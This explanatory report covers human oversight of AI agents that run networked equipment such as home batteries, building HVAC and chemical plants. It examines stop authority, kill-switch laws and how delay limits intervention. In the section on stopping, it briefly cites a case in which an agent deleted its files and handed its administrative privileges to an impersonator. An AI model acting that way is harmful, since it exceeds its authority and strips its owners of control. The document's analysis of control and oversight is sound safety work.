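# Human oversight of AI agents that control many networked physical devices

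## How an AI agent comes to control thousands of devices

An AI agent is an AI system, built on a language model or another learned controller, that chooses and issues commands itself. Companies have begun to connect such agents to operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes. Agents now set cooling valves in buildings and steam valves in chemical plants, and the same methods extend to pumps, heat pumps and home batteries. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, review and correct what an agent does, before, during or after it acts. Engineers solved most of this problem long ago for one machine in one room, where an operator watches the gauges and can reach a switch. An operator responsible for thousands of devices scattered over a region on ordinary internet connections sees none of them directly and has no single switch that reaches them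 all.

### One command down, one reading back

In a hypothetical example, an electricity company puts an agent in charge of 20,000 home batteries. Each can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW, for a total of 100 MW, about the output of a small gas-fired power station. Every five minutes the agent sends each battery a new setpoint, a target value that a simpler device then works to reach, such as 3 kW for a battery or 21 °C for a room. The agent also sends a schedule for the next 24 hours, which the battery stores so that it can carry on if its connection fails. At any moment, 400 of the batteries (2%) are offline.

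At 18:00 the agent combines the latest state of the fleet with forecasts of price and demand, and chooses 3 kW of discharge for a battery in one garage. The command goes first to a cloud service, a set of rented servers that checks whether the agent has permission to command that battery and queues the message with thousands of others. It then goes to the supervisory system, the software the company's staff use to watch and manage the fleet, which logs the command and forwards it over the household's broadband line. In the garage the message reaches the local controller, a small, fast computer beside the battery that carries out setpoints and enforces fixed limits. If the battery is nearly empty or too hot, the local controller rejects the command. Otherwise it drives the actuator, the part that changes something physical. The actuator here is the inverter, which turns the battery's direct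 current into the alternating current the house uses. The local controller adjusts the inverter's output many times a second until the power settles at 3 kW.

Readings travel in the opposite direction, from device to agent, and become older and less detailed along the way. A sensor in the inverter measures 2.9 kW, and the local controller uses that number within milliseconds. The controller might then send a one-minute average to the supervisory system, which stores it. The cloud service adds the average to a district total, and the agent reads the total at 18:05. If the broadband line has failed in the meantime, the supervisory system still holds the last value it received, and a badly designed screen will display that value as though it were current.

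The split between a slow chooser and a fast controller is standard. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models in networked control and finds them mostly acting as slow supervisors. The model revises targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable at millisecond rates. Between revisions the fast controller holds the last values it received, so if a call to the model fails or times out, the equipment stays on its old instructions. The model also needs time to compute, so instructions that arrive at time *t* rest on measurements from *t* − *τ*, where *τ* is the computing time. If *τ* is 20 seconds and new instructions arrive every 300 seconds, the equipment can be acting on measurements that are 320 seconds old, not counting network delay. Du and Chan regard the lack of formal stability proofs for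 such arrangements as the field's central open problem.

### The Purdue model

Engineers usually describe these layers with the Purdue model, which sorts the machines of an industrial site by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The last column shows where the invented battery fleet fits.

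| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance | Battery illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | Inverter and its sensors |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | Controller beside the battery |
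| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble | Supervisory system that forwards setpoints |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Stored process data, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Fleet records and maintenance planning |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office and corporate networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported data | Cloud service and agent |

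The guidance puts predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels but do not send commands back down. The battery agent is an exception because it runs at the top and sends commands through the intermediate levels to a controller at level 1. An error or an intruder in the company's business systems can therefore change how equipment in people's garages operates.

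### Advice, setpoints and direct control

What happens to an agent's output matters more than the agent's level in the scheme. If the agent only advises, its recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. If it has setpoint control, it writes target values, and a local controller works to reach them within its own limits. Under direct control, the agent positions the actuator itself, for example by setting a valve to 42% open. The agent then replaces the ordinary regulating loop, and only the plant's separate protections remain beneath it.

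One piece of software can hold any of these positions. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and cooling, describes a design that owners introduce in phases. The software at first only monitors, then guides adjustments, and then sends setpoints to the building's controllers over BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment. Where policy forbids automatic control, the owner can carry out the software's recommendations by hand.

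The boundaries between advice, setpoint control and direct control are less clear than the names suggest. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes an assistant from a US national laboratory that reads control-room alarms, proposes a remedy such as changing the output of power stations, and waits for the operator to answer yes or no. This is formally advice, but an operator who has answered yes all week contributes little beyond pressing a key. Setpoints also differ in how much they leave to the local controller. A room may take half an hour to follow a temperature setpoint, which gives the controller plenty to do, while an inverter can follow a power setpoint of 3 kW within about a second, which leaves it almost nothing to do. For batteries, setpoint control is therefore physically close to direct control, although the local limits still apply.

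### What AI is trusted to do now

The longest record of AI agents controlling devices comes from buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in 2022 in two commercial buildings, which built on earlier work in Google's data centres. The agent learned from recorded data because trial and error in an occupied building is expensive and unsafe. It recommended twelve setpoints and whether to switch equipment on or off, and it returned control to the building's existing operating sequence whenever it had no safe action available. The savings were 13% in a mixed-use building and 9% in a university's chiller plant.

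*From Data to Valves* (2026) documents a working system that controls equipment more directly. Every five minutes, a forecaster predicts how conditions in each space will change, an agent chooses how to set each chilled-water valve, and the system uses a separate estimate to check whether the choice helped. Building managers normally leave these valves to a control loop that an engineer tuned once, at commissioning. The new system keeps learning from the building's data, so an operator who understood its behavior in spring may not understand it in autumn.

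One supplier's agent can also spread across many sites. ACHR News, a trade publication, reports that BrainBox AI, owned by the equipment maker Trane Technologies, autonomously runs heating and cooling at three Amazon grocery warehouses in North America. Energy use fell by nearly 15%, and the companies plan to extend the system to more than 30 sites. Language models are at an earlier stage. According to the review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), the evidence from real buildings comes mostly from a single programme, Office-in-the-Loop, which reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks in one office, with people in the loop. The review also criticises simulation studies for leaving out network delay, equipment faults and operator intervention, which are the conditions an overseer most needs to know about.

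Chemical plants have gone furthest with direct control. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column with two valves that conventional automation could not manage, so operators worked them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company, which supplies control systems, handed the valves to a learned agent in steps. The agent first trained on a simulator, then proposed valve settings that operators typed into the control system, and finally moved the valves directly. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the plant's technical team verified the agent's connections to the safety and alarm systems before the last step. The first live run lasted 35 days in early 2022 and needed no manual intervention.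 The agent is still in routine use. It keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and steam consumption has fallen by 40%.

Staff at Yokkaichi could simply stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. But during the first run, operators telephoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether it was all right to do so, because the agent was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

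Larger plants have followed. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases out of raw natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers introduced the agents in three phases and kept the existing control system's safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and needed far fewer manual interventions. The announcement doesn't specify how often the agents send commands or who may override them.

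Other chemical companies use AI mainly to advise operators. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, Evonik runs models that learned from more than a million simulated operating states and that recommend an efficient operating point within seconds. The recommendation appears on a dashboard and the operator decides whether to follow it. Steam use per unit of product has dropped by about 6%. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi in which the software makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell (2026) expects the product to let each operator take responsibility for more of a plant. Companies that sell or run these systems supplied the savings figures for all these plants, so the figures are better evidence of what owners now permit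 than of how well the systems work.

Grid control rooms have been more cautious. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, addressed AI in real-time operation in a November 2024 white paper. Since then, operators and their research bodies have described using AI for decision support. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for staff. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built an assistant that explains grid alarms in plain English. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) lists basic suggested actions among this year's additions to the assistant, which is designed to keep operational data separate from the language model.

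The California grid operator uses AI agents every day to review requests to take equipment out of service. It coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators, plus 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of agents analyses the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes, while another agent watches critical outages continuously and raises alerts. Khuhro's company, OATI, built the system, so the favourable assessment comes from a vendor, but the division of authority is clear enough. The agents change nothing on the grid themselves, and human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

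A chemical company will let an agent move a valve, but grid operators do not yet let one open a circuit breaker. This is probably because a distillation column has one owner, one control room and a familiar control system to fall back on, whereas a mistake on the grid can spread to people who had no part in it. The battery fleet fits neither pattern, because it is outside the grid operator's control room but its agent moves 100 MW on the same grid.

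### From one machine to a fleet

How much any of this matters depends on the equipment. In an office ventilation system, an agent sets fans and dampers. If they all stop, the air grows stale over tens of minutes, people complain, and somebody opens a window, so switching everything off is tolerable. In a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, an agent sets the flow of cooling water. The reaction speeds up steeply as the temperature rises, but the cooling removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the water. Past a certain point the cooling cannot catch up, and the reactor may be minutes from that point. Switching everything off, including the cooling, may be the worst available action.

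The number of batteries in the fleet and their distance add further difficulties, one of which is delay. If the agent sends a wrong setpoint at 18:00, the setpoint normally stands until 18:05, even if the agent notices the error at once. In those five minutes, a fleet at full power moves more than 8 MWh. If the error switches every battery from full charging to full discharging, it causes a 200 MW swing on the grid.

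The operator also lacks information. The 400 silent batteries, with a combined power of up to 2 MW, may be following the last command, an older schedule or nothing at all, and which batteries are silent keeps changing. The operator sees the other 19,600 as averages and totals, which can hide a few hundred misbehaving units.

The battery company's agent is also harder to stop. At Yokkaichi, an operator stops one program in one control room, and the column returns to ordinary control. If the battery company switches off its agent, 20,000 stored schedules remain in force, with up to 24 hours of commands still to run. To cancel them, the company has to get a message to every garage, including the 400 where the connection is down.

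## What oversight means and who may order a stop

If the battery agent starts to misbehave, somebody has to decide to cancel those 20,000 stored schedules. The company needs to know in advance who that person is, what they must see before cancelling, and whether they may act without calling anyone. Companies and lawmakers tend to call all of this human oversight, a term that covers several quite different jobs.

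### Control, oversight, monitoring and intervention

Policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and purpose. Control takes place before or while a system runs, as part of day-to-day operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent future ones. The paper uses "supervision" to cover both.

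Control in this sense includes an operator canceling a bad command before it goes out, or a rule in a battery's local controller that rejects any discharge below 10% charge. Oversight includes a monthly audit of the agent's logs, or a law that makes the company pay for damage.

Monitoring is narrower than either. It means watching what the agent and the equipment do, whether by a person or an automatic check. Intervention means changing what they do. Manheim and Homewood take from older management research the idea that control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By that definition, someone who can only watch has no control.

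Oversight and control overlap. Manheim and Homewood use the term active oversight when a person follows the system live and steps in, and they accept that oversight can prevent a failure only if it triggers some form of control. The distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the factory's control if the factory counts as one system, but an outside overseer if the line and the inspection count as separate systems. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, but they want the company to write down, for each risk, which method deals with it, when the method acts, what people do, what conditions it depends on and how it can fail.

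In law and in ordinary use, oversight includes what Manheim and Homewood call control. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists a stop button under human oversight, although pressing one is control by their definition.

### Before, during and after the action

People can exercise oversight in this broad sense at three moments. They can require the agent to get approval before each action, which is often called having a human in the loop. They can hold a veto, so that the agent acts unless a person steps in, which is called having a human on the loop. Or they can review what the agent has already done.

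Approval and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. If the operator has left the desk, every action that needs approval has to wait, which may cost money or leave equipment following old instructions. If actions instead go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, every error gets through.

In the battery illustration, the agent sends 5.76 million setpoints a day (20,000 setpoints, 288 times). Nobody can approve them one by one, so the company would have to ask for approval of something larger, such as a daily schedule. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who approves a computation whose result is already fixed gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight". They don't reject human approval altogether, but they expect the company to show that its arrangement works.

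A veto is useful only if the operator understands the system, can detect a failure and has time to act before harm occurs. Some processes run too fast for anyone to supervise. Fuel injection in a car is one, so engineers set its limits in advance and the hardware enforces them.

Reviewing an action afterwards works best where somebody can undo the mistake. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer can often reverse it. The battery company can refund a household whose battery discharged at the wrong hour, but it cannot undo a power cut. It can still use the review to prevent a repeat and warn other firms, which is why Manheim and Homewood argue against letting companies keep accidents secret.

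They also suggest a crude measure for use when nothing better exists. It is the share of cases the method reaches, multiplied by the share of failures it detects among them and the share of detected failures that somebody corrects. Suppose the battery company's review reaches the 98% of batteries that are online, detects 90% of their faults and corrects 80% of those in time. The product is about 71%, so almost three in ten faults remain uncorrected even though each rate is at least 80%.

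### Three operators

Suppose the battery company employs three people, each of whom it describes to a regulator as its human oversight.

A planner approves the fleet's schedule every afternoon but sees no individual command, and the agent revises its setpoints every five minutes. The planner's approval controls the agent only if the agent must stay close to the schedule. If the approved schedule shows 60 MW of discharge at 18:00 but the agent may go to 100 MW when the price rises, the planner has approved a forecast. If software rejects any command that would take the fleet more than 10 MW away from the schedule, the planner has set a limit, though the planner's own job is the same in both cases.

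A duty engineer has a stop button but cannot see what the fleet is doing. The engineer can end the agent's activity, which is a form of control, but cannot detect a failure, and Manheim and Homewood consider detection indispensable to any kind of oversight. In practice the engineer will press the button when somebody else calls to report a problem, or out of nervousness. A needless stop on a cold evening could remove up to 100 MW from the grid when homes need it.

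An analyst who sees every reading and understands the agent well, but needs a manager's permission to intervene, is only monitoring the agent. If the manager takes 15 minutes to answer, the agent issues three more rounds of commands in that time, and a fleet at full power moves 25 MWh.

Together, the three have most of what the company needs, and the easiest improvement is probably to give the analyst the stop button and a written list of conditions for using it. Even that may not be enough, because the operators at Yokkaichi had both the instruments and a way to stop the AI, and they still telephoned a colleague first.

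### Four questions about any stop

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, starts from a similar observation. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a switch is a device whereas stopping is something people have to organise, and that the organisation has to answer four questions:

- What can technically be stopped, at which point, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may order the stop, and over whose objections?
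- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people judge or dispute that evidence?

People can fail to stop a machine even when anyone present may do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

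Industrial regulators have had to divide authority more carefully, because wrongly stopping a refinery can itself cause a hazardous release. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The company must connect the employee who notices a danger with the operator who decides. General US law gives that employee only the right to refuse the work.

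Stopping the agent would not by itself stop the battery fleet, because the stored schedules remain in effect after the agent is shut down. Authority to stop the system is also divided. The supplier of the AI model can cut off the model, the cloud provider can shut down the servers and the battery company can block commands, but Perez points out that with agents of this kind each party can usually stop only its own part. Whoever has authority must also be able to prove it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

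The company could decide in advance what evidence requires a stop, such as the fleet's measured output differing from the approved schedule by 10 MW for two minutes. It should take that measurement from meters whose records the agent cannot alter. It is easier to overlook the question of whose knowledge counts. A householder who smells burning knows more about that battery than anyone in the control room, but nothing about the other 19,999. Perez finds that AI laws leave such bystanders out, and proposes that equipment under an agent's control carry a marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password. That would protect the householder's garage but would not stop a fleet-wide error, which no householder could see.

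### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit organisation's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez set 80 aside to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Removing the cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

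In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of Perez's 972 cases, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of those, where the means existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use. In cases of physical harm, however, the gap was technical in 51 of 64, and for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, it was technical in 30 of 35. A law that lets an official order a stop would have achieved little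 where the gap was technical, because nobody had built the means to carry it out.

The database collects failures that became public, so it seldom includes stops that prevented harm, and the 80% is not a failure rate for AI systems in general. Perez also does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. A 2016 case in which a security robot collided with a small child in a Californian shopping mall therefore counts as unstopped, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting. The share of legal gaps is large partly because a rule fixed in advance counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

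The result for physical harm matters most for agents that control equipment, but it has the weakest evidence. Perez had not planned that breakdown in advance and labels it exploratory. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots (mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice), 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. The other 9 included navigation apps and missile defence. Fleets of batteries or heat pumps do not appear as a group. The study gives a reason to check that a stop exists before arguing about who may order it, but it cannot show how often such fleets lack one.

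### What the law demands

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with an AI system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a violation. The low proportion exaggerates the gap, since thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as rules on grid connections or chemical plants, which may well require shutdown equipment.

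The table sets three of these laws beside one American state law and one bill.

| Law | What it demands | Who may order the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a way to halt them in a safe state | The person the deploying company assigns to oversight | In force, but this duty applies to critical infrastructure only from 2 December 2027 |
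| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Developers, users and service providers must activate an emergency shutdown on request, unless they have good cause to refuse | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | The companies themselves, or the responsible state agency | In force since 1 March 2026 |
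| Montana, Right to Compute Act | Companies that let AI control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy | Nobody | Enacted in 2025 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large AI developers must be able to halt a model, cut off access and shut the technology down | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a defined incident | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not enacted as of October 2026 |

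The EU's rule is the most specific about design. It requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and, unusually, that the system end up in a safe state. However, the Act does not define a safe state or specify what evidence should lead the overseer to press the button, and it gives no public authority the power to press it. A separate article requires the company using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, so the company judges the risk of its own use.

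The Act's stop-button requirement also does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists by sector, including critical infrastructure. Even then, the Act counts AI in the electricity supply as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component. An agent that schedules home batteries to earn money on the power market might not qualify, although an error in it could cause a 200 MW swing in power.

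Where the Act does apply, it mostly governs who must inform whom. A company that suspends a system must tell the provider and the authorities, and a provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and customers. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, while the battery agent issues new commands every five minutes. Responsibility can also move away from the firm best able to act. If the battery company put its own name on a high-risk agent or substantially modified it, the company would legally become the provider. The original supplier might still run the model but would owe only cooperation, information and technical access.

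South Korea's law has the opposite weakness. It lets many officials request a shutdown and obliges the recipient to comply, but the science minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency could therefore lawfully demand a shutdown from a company that was never required to build the function. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work but does not close this gap.

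Montana's Act, which is not among Perez's forty, mainly protects people's right to own and use computing power. Its clause on critical infrastructure requires a policy after the system is in use. This fits Perez's description of American state AI laws as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose but giving no one the power to interrupt a running system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be the first US law to give a public authority the power to order a stop. The Secretary could order a company to limit, suspend or shut down its technology, and the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

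For the battery fleet, such an order would probably go to the firm that runs the underlying model, because the bill covers developers above a certain size. The agent would stop sending instructions, but the stored schedules would still run. The bill would partly address this problem by having the Secretary consider requiring a switch to a backup system and weigh the risk that a stop disrupts critical infrastructure.

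### Whether a stop should need a person

The official advice and Perez disagree about the role of people. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its eight partner agencies tell infrastructure owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. They cite safety and delay, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. In their view, people supply context that the AI lacks, and operators who take part in decisions stay in practice for when they have to run the plant themselves. The guidance is voluntary, and the plants that already let agents move valves directly have gone further than it recommends.

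Perez thinks that this kind of rule often gives people the tasks they do worst. People defer to a machine when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, and lose concentration when they watch something that rarely requires action. Airline pilots, for example, must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, even though they have the training, authority and controls to do it. Perez concludes that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and calls a person afterwards, or one that overrides the person, as some certified flight-control systems already do.

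The pilots' record is good evidence against relying on a person to make a stop happen, but it doesn't show that automatic stops do better. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Automatic systems also raise false alarms, and CISA lists unnecessary downtime from AI alarm errors as a risk.

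The two positions mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The agencies want a person involved before an agent acts on equipment, while Perez is concerned with what happens once the agent has gone wrong. They also overlap, since the agencies recommend thresholds at which a plant falls back to ordinary automation without anyone's approval at the time, and Perez wants people to have a manual stop within reach. They do conflict over fast processes. No operator can approve commands that arrive every second, so for such equipment the agencies' advice amounts to keeping AI out of active control, whereas Perez's approach would allow AI control if the automatic stop were good enough.

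On the battery fleet, who should order a stop probably depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. A local controller should disconnect its own overheating battery without waiting for anyone, since a false alarm removes at most 5 kW from the grid. A command that halts all 20,000 batteries can remove 100 MW at once, and a false alarm on that scale could do more damage than the original fault. The case for a human decision is much stronger there, provided that the person can see the state of the grid and has the authority to act within minutes. Restarting the agent is usually less urgent, so someone has time to examine the evidence. Yet none of the forty instruments that Perez examined specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

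## Delay and the limits of human attention

Authority to stop an agent is worth little to someone who hears of the fault too late. A person can prevent harm only if five steps together take less time than the harm needs to develop:

detection + notification + decision + transmission + physical response < time until harm

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a sensor or automatic check registers it, and notification lasts from then until a person knows about it. The decision includes working out what has gone wrong and getting any permission needed. Transmission is the time the correcting command takes to reach the equipment, and physical response is the time the equipment takes to change. The time until harm also runs from the start of the fault, and it ends when a correction can no longer help, which may be well before anyone sees damage. In an overheating chemical reactor,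 it ends when the cooling can no longer bring the temperature under control.

Suppose the battery company's agent sends every battery a wrong setpoint at 18:00. An alarm that uses one-minute averages and triggers after two minutes of deviation takes about three minutes to detect the error. The alarm reaches the operator in 10 seconds, the operator decides in three minutes, the stop command reaches the online batteries in 30 seconds, and their inverters respond in one second. The total is 6 minutes 41 seconds, by which time the agent has already sent its 18:05 setpoints. That is soon enough if the error only loses money on the power market. If the error overloads a power line that disconnects itself after one minute, the operator cannot prevent the disconnection, even by deciding instantly.

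### From milliseconds to hours

The table applies the condition to four processes. The figures are round numbers for illustration, and they assume an alert operator who is already looking at the right screen.

| Fault | Detection | Notification | Decision | Transmission | Physical response | Total | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | 20 ms | 1 s | 10 s | 1 s | 50 ms | 12 s | 0.2 s |
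| Sudden loss of a large power station | 0.5 s | 1 s | 30 s | 1 s | 1 s | 34 s | 2 s |
| Cooling failure in a chemical reactor | 30 s | 5 s | 2 min | 1 s | 1 min | 3.6 min | 10 min |
| Heating failure in an office building | 15 min | 5 min | 30 min | 1 min | 1 h | 1.9 h | 6 h |

Nobody can react to a short circuit in time, so relays (devices that detect abnormal current) open the circuit breakers automatically. People have slightly longer to react to the loss of a power station. The grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz in Europe, falls when generation drops below demand. If it falls by 0.5 Hz per second, it reaches 49 Hz in two seconds, when automatic equipment in continental Europe starts to disconnect customers.

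The reactor's operator has about six minutes to spare. If the operator needed a manager's permission and had to wait 15 minutes for it, as the battery company's analyst does, the response would come too late. Almost any arrangement works in the office building. In the other cases, the decision takes more than half of the total time, so a faster network would help the operator very little.

### The Iberian blackout

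On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Investigators identified no cause involving an AI agent, but they timed the failure to the second. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026.

The problem was high voltage. Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power with it, which is power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so the voltage rises when that equipment disconnects. Many generators in Spain were absorbing reactive power and had protection that disconnected them if the voltage went too high. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining generators.

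The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators damp the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
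| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, fails |

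Operators had 79 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the moment the two countries began to fall out of step, and only 22 seconds from the first large disconnection. They could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to decide whether to connect the rest and then switch it by hand, and they couldn't do so in time. They had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pushed the voltage too low.

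The official scale for grading such incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. According to a section of the final report reposted in the blog entry *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. Investigators use the scale to classify events afterwards, but an alarm with the same threshold would not have sounded.

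The panel partly supports more automation for the shunt reactors. Power Magazine reports a recommendation to switch them automatically, although the trade publication Enlit describes a more cautious one, to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. But Spain and Portugal already had automatic defence plans, which disconnected customers as designed and still didn't stop the collapse. Engineers had designed the plans mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and this failure came from high voltage.

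Automatic protection also drove the cascade. Some generators disconnected at voltages below the limits that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. This complicates the case for letting each battery's local controller disconnect the battery without approval, because 20,000 controllers with the same voltage threshold could disconnect their batteries at almost the same moment.

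### How a late correction makes things worse

Sometimes a late intervention does more harm than none. The simplest case is a quantity that someone corrects in proportion to its last known error. Call the error *x*, the correction rate *k* and the age of the readings *d*. Then

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

where *x*′ is the rate at which the error changes. With fresh readings (*d* = 0) the error shrinks at any positive *k*. With old readings it shrinks only if *k* times *d* is below π/2, about 1.57.

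At the limit, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, as in *x*(*t*) = sin(*ωt*), where *ω* sets the speed of the swing. This error changes at the rate *ω* cos(*ωt*), and the correction is −*k* sin(*ωt* − *ωd*). The two are equal when *ωd* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*, so the limit is *kd* = π/2. The error dies away when *kd* is below that value, and each swing is larger than the last when *kd* is above it.

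With readings 10 minutes old, *k* must stay below about 0.157 per minute, which means the operator must remove less than about 15.7% of the displayed error each minute. Suppose the battery fleet is discharging 20 MW too much and the operator corrects at 20% per minute. For the first 10 minutes the screen still shows an excess of 20 MW, so the operator cuts the discharge by 4 MW every minute. By then the fleet is discharging 20 MW too little, but the screen has only just begun to show any improvement, so the operator keeps cutting. The shortfall reaches 30 MW after 15 minutes, and after about 34 minutes the fleet is discharging 42 MW too much, more than twice the original error.

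At 3% per minute the error shrinks without overshooting, but 5.5 MW remains after half an hour. To avoid overshoot, *kd* must not exceed about 0.37, so with a 10-minute delay *k* can be at most about 3.7% per minute.

An operator who remembers the commands already sent can do better than the equation allows, by adjusting the old reading for their expected effect or by making one correction and waiting. Engineers build controllers that do the same with a model of the equipment. These methods depend on the equipment responding as predicted, which is doubtful when the operator is intervening because something is behaving strangely.

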